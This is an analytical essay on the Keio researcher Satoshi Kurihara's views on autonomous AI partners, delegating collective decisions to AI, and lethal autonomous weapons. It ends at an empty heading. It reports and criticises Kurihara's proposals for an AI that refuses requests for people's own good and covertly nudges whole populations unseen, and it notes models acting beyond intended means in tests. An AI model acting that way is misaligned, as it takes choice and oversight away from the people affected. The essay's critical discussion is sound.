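# Satoshi Kurihara on autonomous AI and human coexistence with AI

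## Kurihara's career and the research behind the views

Satoshi Kurihara (栗原聡) is a Japanese researcher in artificial intelligence (AI), a professor in the Faculty of Science and Technology at Keio University, and a former president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). In technical work, Kurihara studies what groups of simple programs do together. In books, papers and talks, Kurihara has argued that AI is changing from a tool into an autonomous partner, and that people may come to entrust hard collective decisions to it. Kurihara also thinks that the same autonomy makes weapons dangerous, and that careless use of AI harms people's thinking.

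Kurihara's views carry weight in Japan partly because of Kurihara's roles in research funding, ministry advice and the AI profession's debate on ethics. Kurihara is an outside director of the research company OMRON SINIC X, whose published conversation *The Future beyond the AI Society* includes a short biography. It lists the chair of JSAI's ethics committee and a seat on an information-law study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Kurihara also supervises a research programme on social transformation at the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a public funder, and directs a Keio centre for human-AI symbiosis.

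According to Keio University's *Career* page, Kurihara started in industry at NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, working from April 1992 to September 2004, first in the Basic Research Laboratories and later in the Network Innovation Laboratories. Kurihara became an associate professor at Osaka University in October 2004 and a professor at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo in April 2013, and ran an AI research centre there from July 2016. Kurihara became a professor at Keio in April 2018. The *KURIHARA Satoshi* page in the National Institute of Informatics' national database of research grants lists the same universities in the same order.

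Kurihara received a doctorate in engineering from Keio in March 2000, while at NTT. The thesis title, listed on Keio University's *Kurihara, Satoshi* page, translates as "Research on planning and learning for flexible action selection in dynamic and complex environments". This topic is close to what Kurihara meant by autonomy two decades later.

### The JSAI presidency

Kurihara had worked for JSAI for years before leading it. As a director from 2009 to 2011, Kurihara started the joint meeting of its study groups, which had 1,372 registered participants by December 2025. Kurihara was then editor-in-chief from June 2014 to May 2016. JSAI's *2024 年定時社員総会（第 39 回）* (2024), the papers for its general meeting of 28 June 2024, lists Kurihara as vice-president and as chair of the 2023 conference in Kumamoto.

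Kurihara became the 20th president on that same day in June 2024. JSAI's list of past presidents gives no end date for his term. The previous change of president, on 22 June 2022, also fell on the day of a general meeting, as the cover of JSAI's *2022 年定時社員総会（第 37 回）* (2022) confirms. The society's 2026 meeting was on 29 June, so Yoichi Motomura, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, very probably took over that day.

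Kurihara opened the July 2024 issue of JSAI's journal, *Artificial Intelligence Vol.39 No.4* (2024), with a commentary titled "Now, Unite All of Japan to Boost AI Innovation". The programme for the last conference of the term fit that title. According to JSAI (2026), it had one session for the heads of public research funders, another for university presidents and a third for leaders of Omron, KDDI, Sony and Honda. A tutorial covered modelling emotion for a society in which people live alongside AI and robots. Its title uses 共生 (coexistence, or symbiosis), Kurihara's term for the relationship people should have with autonomous AI, so the idea has a following beyond him.

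The society grew quickly in these two years. Attendance at its annual conference rose from 3,567 in 2023 to 3,803 (JSAI, 2025) in May 2024, a month before Kurihara took office. In May 2025 it rose 30 per cent to 4,940, and JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol.40 No.6* (2025) reports record numbers of both talks and participants. The number of presentations rose from 946 in 2024 to 1,186 in 2025 and 1,389 in 2026, when the society met in Gunma (JSAI, 2026) from 8 to 12 June.

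JSAI's membership also started growing again. In the year to March 2024 it lost 95 regular members and 33 student members, leaving 4,594 regular members and 722 students. Two years later it had 5,122 regular members and 956 students, according to the accounts in JSAI (2026).

It is hard to say how much of this was Kurihara's doing. Generative AI was booming, and a society for AI researchers would probably have grown under any leader. Motomura's inaugural address credits the directors, committee members and staff for the society's recent projects, including a series on AI for children's newspapers with the Kyodo news agency and a set of contests called the Japan AI Cup. According to JSAI's list of the ethics committee's work, the committee published recommendations for the society's 40th anniversary on 13 June 2026, about two weeks before the general meeting.

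### Swarms and multi-agent models

Kurihara's Keio profile lists his research keywords as swarm intelligence, complex networks, emergent systems and ambient computing (computing that works in the background and anticipates what a person needs). The first three are related. A multi-agent system consists of many separate programs, called agents, each with its own rules and usually only partial information. Swarm intelligence is problem-solving that arises when many simple agents interact. Ants are the standard example. Each ant follows scent and leaves more of it. A short path gathers scent faster than a long one, so the colony ends up on the short path although no ant has compared the two. Emergence is the general term for group behaviour that nobody designed into the individual members.

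After the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan, people used Twitter to find shelter and rescue, but false rumours spread alongside the useful messages. *An Examination of a Novel Information Diffusion Model* (2016), by Keisuke Ikeda, Takeshi Sakaki, Fujio Toriumi and Kurihara, models this spread by representing every Twitter user as an agent. The agents differ from one another, have daily patterns of life, and pass from one state to another as information reaches them. The model also allows for the several routes by which a message can arrive on Twitter. The paper's abstract is on the Keio University profile.

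In such a model, the course of a rumour emerges from the users' separate behaviour, so a researcher can test remedies by changing what some agents do and running the model again to see whether the rumour still takes hold. The team's stated aim was to suppress false rumours. The 2016 paper evaluates the model's validity, and in 2018 the same four researchers published a further diffusion model, centred on word of mouth, together with a test of a method for suppressing rumours.

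Other projects apply the idea to physical systems. Kurihara co-wrote a 2021 article on autonomous decentralised control of traffic signals, in which signals respond to conditions around them without direction from a central computer. Kurihara also joined a project in which local devices cooperate directly to keep disaster information moving when the internet is down. The research extends to real ants too. In 2018 Kurihara was one of many co-authors of a study of the Japanese carpenter ant, which tells nestmates from strangers by the chemicals on their bodies. The team reconstructed one of the ant's sensory hairs in three dimensions from 352 microscope sections and proposed that it contains a small neural network.

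Kurihara came to the future of AI through agents, not through chatbots as many people did. In May 2024, just before the presidency, Kurihara and Naoki Fukuta introduced a special issue on the past, present and future of agent technologies in JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol.39 No.3* (2024). Kurihara takes the same starting point in a research statement on a second Keio University faculty page, also titled *Kurihara, Satoshi*, arguing that coexistence between people and AI needs a highly autonomous and general architecture, and that building one will take both top-down design and bottom-up interaction among the parts.

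### Automatic and autonomous

Kurihara defines autonomy most clearly in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* (2021), a paper in the policy journal of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The title means roughly "The true nature of the AI threat argument, and the coexistence of people and AI".

Kurihara begins with tool-type AI (道具型AI), where the user decides what the AI is for and how to use it. In March 2021, Kurihara judged that all AI at the time was of this type and was still an extension of the pocket calculator. One consequence is that people, rather than AI, take other people's jobs, using AI as the tool.

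Kurihara distinguishes automatic machines from autonomous ones by where the goal is. Japanese has a term for an automatic washing machine, but nobody speaks of an autonomous one. (Japanese also calls self-driving "automatic driving", where English speakers often say "autonomous".) Kurihara admits that the two kinds of machine are hard to tell apart from the outside. An automatic machine carries out behaviour that its maker fixed in advance, and the goal stays with the maker. An autonomous system (自律型AI, when it is an AI) holds the goal itself and has to work out which action suits its situation.

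People may still set the goal. Kurihara describes a system that achieves a goal it has been given, and he counts a machine rewriting its own goal among the things developers must prevent. So "autonomous" here means that the machine chooses how to reach its goal, not what the goal is.

Kurihara models autonomy on living things, which have it in very different degrees. An insect has the goal of staying alive. It takes in signals through its antennae and other senses, and inborn rules select one of its inborn behaviours. Humans, in his account, have the same goal, although they don't think about survival when doing things like homework. They differ from insects partly in having more behaviours and more complex rules, but mostly in how they learn. As they gain experience, they change how they respond and add new behaviours. Kurihara therefore proposes reserving the word "autonomy" for systems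 that can try out different behaviours, and acquire new ones, in pursuit of a goal.

By that standard, the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are automatic machines, even if they seem to have a will of their own. Roughly speaking, insects are automatic too, while animals that learn are autonomous.

Kurihara's argument uses two tests of autonomy, and the insect passes only the first. It has a goal and selects actions to reach it, so Kurihara first describes it as autonomous in a way very close to automatic. But it does not learn, and a few lines later he groups it with the machines. The learning test is easier to apply. People could argue for a long time about whether a vacuum cleaner has the goal of a clean floor or only its maker does, but an observer can check whether it ever does anything new.

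Kurihara thinks people respond more to how a machine looks and moves than to how it works. A Roomba therefore seems conscious and active to them, and they can easily come to worry that such a machine might harm them. On this view, some of the fear of AI comes from attributing autonomy to machines that have none.

### The flash crash

Kurihara argues that tool-type AI is not necessarily safe, even though it does only what its makers set it to do. The main example is the flash crash, a sudden plunge in share prices that lasts moments. Kurihara writes that high-speed automated trading is generally thought to be the main cause, and that programs are said to make more than half of all share trades, but the paper gives no source for either statement. The trading programs have no autonomy and follow instructions of the form "if this condition holds, sell that share at this price".

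The example is hypothetical and needs only two rules. Almost every program on the market sells in bulk if the price falls past a certain level within a short time. A few also sell in bulk if words like "disaster" or "terrorism" suddenly appear in many Twitter posts, because their engineers thought this second rule sensible.

One day there is a burst of such posts. A program with the second rule detects it and sells, and several others sell at the same moment. The price drops sharply, which meets the condition in the first rule, so nearly every program sells almost at once and the price collapses. Each program did what its engineer intended, and the engineer could have checked every line of it beforehand without finding a fault.

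Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 100 programs, each bulk sale takes 0.3 per cent off the original price, and the first rule applies once the price has fallen by 2 per cent. If six programs watch Twitter, their sales lower the price by 1.8 per cent and nothing more happens. If seven do, the price falls by 2.1 per cent, the other 93 programs sell, and the price ends up 30 per cent down. One more program watching Twitter, as well made as the rest, is enough to cause a crash. The danger comes less from the number of programs than from the rule that nearly all of them share, a point Kurihara leaves implicit.

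Kurihara says engineers could in theory write the remedy into the programs if they could foresee what the group will do. In practice, the programs are complex and trade at great speed, and every firm keeps its algorithm secret as intellectual property, so nobody can study the whole group in advance. Kurihara then asks readers to imagine the same thing happening among weapons.

Kurihara calls the flash crash "negative" emergence, the same kind of event as ants finding a short path or fireflies coming to flash in unison, but with a bad outcome. The paper also describes society as emerging from what individuals do. Although emergence makes a crowd of trading programs unpredictable, Kurihara wants engineers to use it. A future AI partner living among people will meet situations that its training data did not cover, and it will have to respond on the spot, from the bottom up. Kurihara thinks this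 requires emergent methods alongside learned knowledge.

### Main books to 2021

The titles and dates come from the Keio University profile, with English versions of the Japanese titles.

- September 2019: *AI兵器と未来社会 キラーロボットの正体* (AI weapons and future society: the true nature of killer robots), Asahi Shimbun Publications. Kurihara is the sole author.
- December 2019: *AI事典 第3版* (Encyclopedia of AI, third edition), Kindai Kagaku-sha. Kurihara is one of seven editors, with more than 100 contributors.
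- March 2020: *スマートマシンはこうして思考する* (How smart machines think), Misuzu Shobo. This is Sean Gerrish's book in Japanese translation, with a commentary by Kurihara.
- October 2021: *RE-END 死から問うテクノロジーと社会* (RE-END: questioning technology and society from the standpoint of death), BNN. Kurihara is a contributor.

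## The case for autonomous AI as a trusted partner

*人と AI の共生がもたらす社会変容* (*Social Transformation Emerged by the Symbiosis between Humans and AI*, 2024) explains why Kurihara thinks people should want autonomy in AI. His 2021 article in the same ministry journal mostly explained what autonomy is. The 2024 paper ends by predicting that people will freely hand some of their hardest collective decisions to AI because they trust it. Kurihara reaches this prediction in several steps, and the early ones are much easier to accept than the later ones.

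### Acting before anyone asks

Kurihara starts from the premise that a tool can do no more than its user thinks of doing with it. ChatGPT can answer a huge range of questions, but he considers it general-purpose only in the way a multi-bladed pocket knife is. A camper still has to pick the blade, and a clumsy camper gets little out of the knife. An autonomous AI would be like a knife that assesses the situation and opens the right blade itself.

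An autonomous AI needs a goal from its designer, which can be as abstract as "keep the house clean" or "support my work". The AI then works out concrete sub-goals and chooses when and how to pursue them. Kurihara expects people to welcome this because they like an easy life and find giving detailed orders a nuisance.

In 2024 Kurihara thought that ChatGPT still lacked much of what a trusted partner needs. It could reason at length over what it had learned in training, but it could not by itself continuously monitor its surroundings and change course when something unexpected happened. A partner would also have to model what a person is thinking, including what that person thinks of it. Kurihara did not expect such a partner to take long to develop, and he noted that developers were already turning language models into agents.

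An AI with these abilities could offer *omotenashi*, the Japanese ideal of hospitality, in which a host works out a guest's needs and meets them before the guest does anything. The idea grew out of Kurihara's older interest in ambient computing, in which, as he put it in 2021, the system rather than the person starts the interaction.

Kurihara says that as people deal with such an AI over time, they will come to trust it in a new way. People trust a tool when it works accurately, but they would trust a partner when they felt sure that it was acting for their sake and not exploiting them, even if it sometimes refused their requests. His example is a child who wants juice in a park on a hot day. There is no danger of heatstroke, and the parent says no because too many sweet drinks would harm the child's health in the long run. A tool-type AI would fetch the juice, and people would stop using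 it if it refused.

The example shows that a goal can give a machine grounds for refusing a request. A machine that only carries out requests can refuse one only under a rule that its maker wrote in advance. Chatbots already refused some requests under such rules in 2024, and people went on using them, so Kurihara overstates how quickly a refusal drives users away. The parent in the story also has an authority over the child that no adult has over another, and most adults would want a say in which of their wishes an AI may overrule.

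### The conflict of scales

Kurihara wants this kind of trust for more than household help. He thinks humanity faces problems it can no longer solve on its own, and he bases this view on an argument about scale.

Cells make up a body and people make up a society, but in both cases the whole behaves in its own way and constrains its parts. What is best for the whole is almost never what is best for each part. For example, a surgeon cannot operate on a stomach without killing the cells along the cut.

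Kurihara's example from society is Tesla, whose cars have had accidents while their Autopilot driving software was in use. The company carries on, and Kurihara has heard that Elon Musk has never formally apologised. According to Kurihara, Musk's reason is that the system makes society as a whole safer. To illustrate with invented numbers, if human drivers kill 100 people a year on some set of roads and the software would kill 60, holding it back for three years to perfect it would lead to 120 more deaths. But some of the 60 would be people whom a human driver would not have killed, and the lower total would not comfort their families. Musk's argument also depends on Autopilot being safer than human drivers, which Kurihara does not check.

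Kurihara says the larger scale usually takes priority because everything below depends on it. When a body dies, so do all of its cells, which he puts at 60 trillion. But the parts also matter, since changes in them change the whole. He admits it is hard to say how much weight they should get.

An ant in a line does not know that the line exists, but people can now see the larger system they belong to. For most of history, ordinary people saw little beyond their own surroundings, and only a few rulers could judge matters at the scale of a country, sometimes sacrificing individuals to keep it stable. The internet gave everyone that wider view, and social media let individuals affect what they saw. Television news now cuts from a war between states to footage of its effects on particular people, and Kurihara thinks this leaves viewers confused about whether to judge events at the scale of states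 or of individuals.

Individuals still make the decisions for society. They find it very hard to adopt a policy that abandons many people, even if it would preserve society, so they favour individual interests and society gets worse. Kurihara thinks this is why humans may be unable to solve climate change and war alone. In his view, an autonomous AI could take individual interests into account and still propose drastic measures without hesitation. He does not think a tool could, because its user's wishes might influence the answer.

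Much of this is a fair description of why climate policy is hard, but the conclusion that self-help fails is too strong. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without advice from AI. Kurihara wrote in 2024 that the failure of self-help seemed almost self-evident. The next year, Kurihara (2025) wrote that self-help is impossible in *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット*, slides for a talk to a Japanese society that studies security and trade. He gives no case-by-case argument for this in either the paper or the slide.

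### Explanation, success and delegation

Kurihara doesn't expect politicians or the public to accept drastic proposals from a machine just because the proposals are good. He discusses two things that might persuade them.

Kurihara thinks trust in an AI depends partly on whether it can explain its decisions in terms people understand. He sees little use in the transparency many people call for, which would let outsiders see how the system produced a decision. Nobody can follow the exact workings of a network with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and he doubts that following them would help anyone. He illustrates the kind of explanation people need with a Japanese proverb, "when the wind blows, the bucket makers prosper", which stands for a long and surprising chain of causes. A trustworthy AI should be able to go back along such a chain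 and explain each link. Kurihara expects progress in causal inference, the technique of working out what causes what, to make this possible.

The proverb is an awkward choice, because Japanese speakers also use it to mock far-fetched reasoning, in which each step sounds plausible but the conclusion is absurd. A fluent language model can produce such a chain of reasoning for almost any conclusion, and the chain need not match what actually led to the output. Checking whether it does requires some of the transparency that Kurihara sets aside. Kurihara comes closest to answering this in the 2021 paper, which points out that no engineer understands every line of a modern operating system either, and concludes that the realistic answer is for AI to monitor AI. That may well help, but people then need a reason to trust the monitoring AI.

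The other is experience. People would follow an AI's judgement on easy problems, find that they were better off for it, and go on to harder ones. In time, delegating complex decisions would become normal. Kurihara insists that this would not be rule by machines. The delegation would be "based on trust, not domination", in the words of the English abstract. He says that people already follow instructions from their phones, and that choosing to follow an AI they trust would be quite different from being forced to.

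A record of success is good evidence only about similar cases. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions without an error, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, provided the next decision comes from the same pool as the first thousand. A decision about a country's energy supply does not come from the same pool as decisions about train times. The energy decision may also be impossible to score, since nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out.

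People tend to extend their trust anyway. The legal scholar Susumu Hirano describes automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's predictions and recommendations too much, in *AI に不適合なアルゴリズム回避論*, which appeared in the journal volume before Kurihara's. Hirano opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a warning of an American nuclear attack, doubted it on instinct, and so helped avert a war. Hirano also argues against writers who worry about the opposite mistake, that people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own.

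Kurihara gives an example of the same problem in a later journal article on security, *AI による人の変容と安全保障についての考察* (2026). He describes the Israeli military's use of Lavender, an AI system that listed people in Gaza as probable members of armed groups. By his account, people checked each name at first, but the lists were long and the system seemed fairly accurate, so they came to rely on it and stopped checking, which may have led to more civilian deaths. Their trust was built on past success, as the 2024 paper describes, and it removed the safeguard of human checking. The 2024 paper offers no way to distinguish trust that an AI has earned from trust that people have slipped into.

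The 2025 slides also give a less hopeful reason for delegating, which is that AI should basically be used for judgement because others will use it. They also note worries about hallucination (confident false output) and injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). A government that delegates because its rivals do is not really making the free choice promised in the 2024 paper. By April 2026, Kurihara was treating trust as an open question. In *AI Ethics*, Kurihara (2026) introduces a book by 12 researchers whose subtitle is the question of whether AI can build a relationship of trust with humans, and warns of growing dependence on AI.

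### The Buddha who stays hidden

One passage of the 2024 paper is about a scene in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. The Monkey King flies on a cloud to what he thinks is the end of the world and finds great pillars there, which turn out to be the fingers of the Buddha, whose palm he never left.

Kurihara calls the story a near miss, because the Buddha gave himself away. If he had watched over the world in secret, people would have lived as they pleased while he stepped in now and then to keep the world stable. Kurihara wants the internet to become a palm of this kind. Today it is a place where people act and their worst impulses grow stronger, and it does nothing to look after them. An AI that watched over everyone could step in with nudges, changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forbidding any option. People might then solve global problems, though Kurihara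 adds that they would only believe they had done so by their own efforts.

Kurihara concedes this honestly, but it weakens his earlier claim that following an AI differs from obeying it because people choose to follow. A person who doesn't know the AI exists can't choose to follow it. Kurihara also says that propaganda and subliminal messages are abuses of the same method. A good nudge therefore differs from propaganda in its purpose, which the people being nudged can't examine if they don't know about it.

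The hidden Buddha is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. An AI can't explain an intervention that it is concealing, and people can't learn from its successes if they credit those successes to themselves. Kurihara could resolve this by having people agree in advance to a general policy of nudging. The rules would be public and the nudges would be audited later, but people wouldn't be told about each one. He comes close to this when he writes that the intervention matters whether people notice it or not. But to get that agreement, the Buddha would have to show himself at least once, which is what Kurihara criticises in the novel.

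Kurihara has also seen the danger in unseen help. In 2021 he compared ambient computing to a stagehand in black, whose help leads people to think that their own abilities have grown. He also worried that an AI with a harmful bias could slowly skew the thinking of artists who worked with it, without their noticing. The 2024 paper does not return to this worry, which also applies when an unseen AI guides a whole population.

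### Humanity 2.0

Kurihara calls the society he hopes for Humanity 2.0. It is a response to Society 5.0, the Japanese government's plan to collect data from the physical world, analyse it with AI and feed the results back into daily life. In his essay *人と AIとの共生創発がもたらす Humanity2.0*, he says the plan is right but incomplete because it leaves out the people. Since society only emerges from what individuals do, talk of improving it can draw attention away from those individuals.

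The essay numbers the stages of humanity like software versions. Humanity 0.0 lasted until the Industrial Revolution, and 1.0 is the industrial and information age, in which technology remains a tool. In 2.0, people live with autonomous, general-purpose AI and gain abilities that neither would have alone, which Kurihara calls symbiotic emergence (共生創発). In 3.0, people would connect their brains to computers, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari has imagined.

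Kurihara founded the Keio symbiosis centre on 1 April 2021 to work towards 2.0. Its website, *人とAIとの共生社会実現を目指して*, describes the aim as AI with a "mind" (心) that can understand people's intentions, read the mood of a situation and cope with things it has never encountered. The centre wants such AI to be a trusted companion and to provide labour for an ageing country. Its researchers came from engineering, economics, medicine, law, and environment and information studies. It sought company funding as well as public grants because national projects tend to fix the topic in advance. Keio University's *Center of Advanced Research for Human-AI Symbiosis Society (HASS)* (2025) gives its period of operation as April 2021 to March 2025, but the centre's own site lists it as a co-host of a meeting in December 2025, so it seems to have continued in some form.

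Humanity 2.0 puts individuals ahead of society, but the argument from scale is for an AI that will propose what society needs even when individuals lose by it. Kurihara's partial answer is that society's losses eventually fall on its members. That is true on average, but it does not help the particular person who loses by the AI's proposal.

The juice example cannot close this gap. The parent denies a child something today for the sake of the child's health later, but someone who dies because a government followed an AI's advice gets no later benefit. So a person could trust an AI completely to act for their own good and still have no reason to trust it to weigh their life against other people's. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument, because Kurihara argues for personal trust and then relies on it to justify collective decisions. He softens the claim at the end of the paper,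 where he writes that people may have to make painful decisions based on what the AI presents to them, which leaves the final decision to people.

Kurihara distrusts tool-type AI for social decisions because the user's wishes may influence the answer, but the designer's wishes influence an autonomous AI through the goal it is given. A machine cannot follow the goal "maintain and develop society" until somebody has decided what counts as development and how much each person's interests weigh, which is the question Kurihara calls hard. A designer's bias could also reach further than a user's, affecting everyone the AI guides rather than a single answer. Kurihara accepts that the first design will shape whatever the AI later becomes, and he asks researchers to be careful. The paper does not discuss who should choose the designers or how the public could overrule them.

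### Should an AI have a standing goal?

Others have reached very different conclusions about goals in AI. None of the work below is a reply to Kurihara.

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who published an Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto in June 2025, holds the view closest to Kurihara's. According to a column carried by NDTV, he wants humans and AIs to "live in symbiosis and flourish together". His starting point is more pessimistic than Kurihara's, however. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, the organisers' account of a talk in July 2025, Yamakawa thinks that superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans) is coming whatever people do, that they will not fully control it, and that it might push humanity aside to protect itself. He therefore sees partnership as the best remaining option. He proposes guiding AIs towards ethics favourable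 to humans, having AIs restrain rogue AIs, setting up a mutual defence treaty, and building human organisations that AIs trust. The second proposal resembles Kurihara's idea of having AI monitor AI, but Yamakawa expects governance to pass eventually to AI, whereas Kurihara has people delegate particular judgements.

At the same event, Hitoshi Matsubara, known for work on computer shogi (Japanese chess), questioned whether symbiosis needs autonomy. Shogi programs now beat every human, but professionals such as Sota Fujii study with them, and the game is more popular than before. Matsubara called this symbiosis with a tool. If he is right, people could get much of what Kurihara wants without giving AI a goal of its own.

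Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would go further and keep goals out of the most capable systems. Their "Scientist AI" is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part builds theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It could estimate the effects of a carbon tax, or the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm, so that the action can be blocked. It would not offer *omotenashi*, since it acts on nobody's behalf. Kurihara could also object that the people asking the questions would still influence the answers.

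In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems by how much control the user gives up, from a model that only produces text to one that writes and runs its own code without human limits. They argue that the risks to people grow with each step, and they recommend stopping before the last one. On their view, the autonomy that makes Kurihara's partner more helpful also makes it more dangerous.

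Kurihara's case depends on whether a standing goal makes an AI more or less trustworthy. The argument requires such a goal because without one the AI can neither act first nor refuse for a person's own good. But the AI could also refuse for other reasons, and people may not be able to tell the difference from the outside. The parent in the park is trustworthy because of what the parent wants, but an AI's goals are what people find hardest to check.

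By late 2026 part of Kurihara's forecast had come true. OpenAI and other companies were selling personal agents that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing the web or making purchases. That is a step towards *omotenashi*, but Kurihara's test of trust, that the AI does not exploit its user, is harder to meet for an agent that can spend the user's money than for a household robot.

The evidence on trust is less encouraging. In tests, models have sometimes taken actions that neither their developers nor their users intended. These cases show that a system can pursue its assigned task by means people did not want, though they don't by themselves show that the models had hostile aims. The AI partner Kurihara envisions would be free to choose its means, so this problem bears directly on his proposal.

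## Autonomous weapons and the problem of control

Kurihara wrote about weapons that choose their own means before he described such machines as trusted partners. His 2019 book on killer robots, *AI兵器と未来社会 キラーロボットの正体*, came out five years before the paper on delegation. The argument below comes from later slides on the same subject and a 2021 paper that cites the book. His main point is that "killer robot" covers very different machines. Diplomats instead use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets, and kill, without a person making the final decision.

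### From the handgun to the "Terminator type"

In the 2025 talk on security, Kurihara showed a classification of weapons that he dated to 2019 and said that events had unfortunately gone as he expected. The slides he showed to a study group on information law in November 2020 already included types C′ and D′, which look like later additions.

| Type | How it works | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
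| A | A person pulls the trigger and operates the weapon directly throughout | Handgun |
| B | A person pulls the trigger, and the machine does much of the rest | Tomahawk and homing missiles; air conditioners are on the same level |
| C | The machine follows a programmed procedure, which includes pulling the trigger | "Roomba type": does what its commander expects, but cannot handle anything its programmers did not foresee |
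| C′ | As C, but the machine picks one of several goals to suit the situation | "Versatile Roomba type": seems to have a will of its own, but is basically the same as C |
| D | Several type C weapons work together | Each machine's behaviour is fixed, but the group may do something unexpected |
| D′ | Several type C′ weapons work together | Unexpected behaviour becomes more likely |
| E | The machine decides its own actions to achieve the goal people give it | "Terminator type": what the public imagines an autonomous weapon to be |
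| F | Several type E weapons work together | A group in which every member chooses its own means |
| G | The machine generates its own goals to serve a broader "meta-goal" | Included for reference, as a step towards superintelligence |

Kurihara calls everything from C to F an "autonomous weapon", although he also labels C "automatic". By his own definition of autonomy, a type C weapon is no more autonomous than the vacuum cleaner it is named after. The table therefore contains two thresholds. From C onward, the weapon fires without a person pulling the trigger, and from E onward, it also works out its own means. Diplomats mostly argue about the first threshold, but Kurihara's hopes for AI depend on machines choosing their own means.

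### Two ways to lose control

Type D carries the same danger that caused the flash crash, in which well-made trading programs collectively made a market collapse. Kurihara argued in 2021 that commanders could not relax even if each weapon's control program were perfect, because a real operation uses many machines at once. He applied this even to automatic weapons that a person fires, so keeping a human at the trigger would not remove the danger.

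Kurihara's example was a May 2018 demonstration by China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. Its video showed 119 drones gathering and scattering like a flock of birds, then splitting into two formations to surround a target. American drone formations had reportedly already flown in Afghanistan and Iraq, but a central computer controlled them remotely, and they could lose contact with it. Kurihara judged that drones that carry their own AI and coordinate among themselves are better weapons. But removing the central computer also removes an obvious place from which to notice that the group is going wrong and stop it.

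A manufacturer can test one drone thoroughly but cannot test every combination of drones in a large swarm. A swarm of 119 drones contains 7,021 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

A type E weapon can surprise its commander on its own. Nobody specifies its actions in advance, so nobody can rule out the unacceptable ones beforehand. Kurihara notes that such a weapon is easy for the commander to use, since the commander only has to give it a goal. In both 2020 and 2025, he also asked whether it is unthinkable to use a weapon that people cannot be sure of controlling completely, and he left the question open.

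Ordinary weapons can't be completely controlled either, since missiles go astray and guns jam. But a type E weapon could also fail by pursuing its goal competently. Suppose a commander tells one to protect a convoy, and it decides that the safest course is to clear everybody off the road ahead. A search for faults would not find the problem, because the machine is working as designed.

### The same level as the partner AI

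Kurihara adds a note to type E on the slide saying that AI that lives with people is also at this level. This is the most important line in the classification for his wider argument. A household robot that works out how to keep a house clean and a weapon that works out how to capture a hill share a basic design. People set the goal, and the machine chooses the means.

The two also come out of the same research. In 2021 Kurihara compared LAWS to fakes made with machine learning, as the harmful side of a useful technology. He thought Japan was far behind the United States and China in machine learning but not in autonomy, where it still had a chance to establish itself. So the field where he hopes Japan will do well is also the one that leads to type E weapons. He ends the 2025 slides by asking what academics should do about such dual-use research. He answers only that being aware of the problem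 changes nothing by itself, and that researchers need to talk to the people involved.

If doubts about control are a reason not to use a weapon, they are also a reason for caution about an AI partner. Kurihara defends the partner mainly by appealing to trust, which does not answer those doubts. He could reply that the stakes are lower, because the owner of a robot that throws away the wrong papers can see the mistake and take away its goal. That reply is good for housework but poor for decisions about climate or war, which he also hopes people will come to delegate, because mistakes there could be as deadly as a weapon's and harder to notice.

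### From condemnation to forecast

In the 2021 paper, Kurihara called war outrageous and the killing of people by machines even more outrageous. He wrote that several countries were developing autonomous weapons and that some of these weapons were ready for use. He described the UN's efforts towards a ban as a test of human wisdom.

Kurihara is much less hopeful in the 2025 slides. He predicts that people will eventually let AI decide when to fire. If the enemy lets AI decide, decisions have to be instantaneous, and humans are slower and make more mistakes. Strict rules would make an army's AI weapons less adaptable, and the more adaptable side has the advantage in the field, so armies would end up delegating everything. People would give only very abstract orders to a fully decentralised system, though Kurihara insists that the AI would have to explain itself to them.

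This is a conditional forecast, not a recommendation. Kurihara puts the argument for full delegation under the heading "if results are everything", and just before it he asks whether strict operation of autonomous AI is possible and how people should set its goals. He recommends using AI for sensing and, basically, for judgement, but he does not recommend letting it fire the weapon.

The condition matters because the laws of war exist to stop armies from acting as if results were everything. In 1995, before anyone had used blinding lasers, states agreed to a protocol against them, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. This is a fairly weak precedent for limiting autonomous weapons, though, because armies could do without blinding lasers more easily than they could accept being slower than the enemy.

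Kurihara's point about speed is also stronger for some uses than for others. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. An army choosing which people on a list to attack usually has longer, and the pressure to use AI there comes from the length of the list.

### Ukraine and Lavender

By April 2026 Kurihara was writing as if the forecast had begun to come true. He says that LAWS were used after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, that the world saw their "overwhelming advantages", and that the development of drones with AI is now accelerating. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. This supports his claim that such weapons are in use, but it does not establish how often they have acted alone in Ukraine or that acting alone made them effective, since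 a drone can also be devastating when a person chooses every target.

Kurihara writes that Israeli military intelligence developed Lavender, a system for listing probable members of armed groups in Gaza, and that the system analysed data on tens of thousands of residents. He calls the story well known, but his account of how the checking of targets declined is disputed. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and has said that its analysts examine targets independently.

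If the account is right, it shows how human control can fail without any autonomous weapon. Lavender produced names, but people ordered the strikes. Suppose, for illustration, that a system lists 100 people a day. Checking each for half an hour takes 50 hours, while half a minute each takes 50 minutes. If 95 of the names are correct, a hurried checker who approves them all will nearly always be right but will still approve five wrong people every day. A rule that a human must make the final decision would not prevent this unless it also guaranteed the checker enough time and information to reject a name.

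### The case for binding rules

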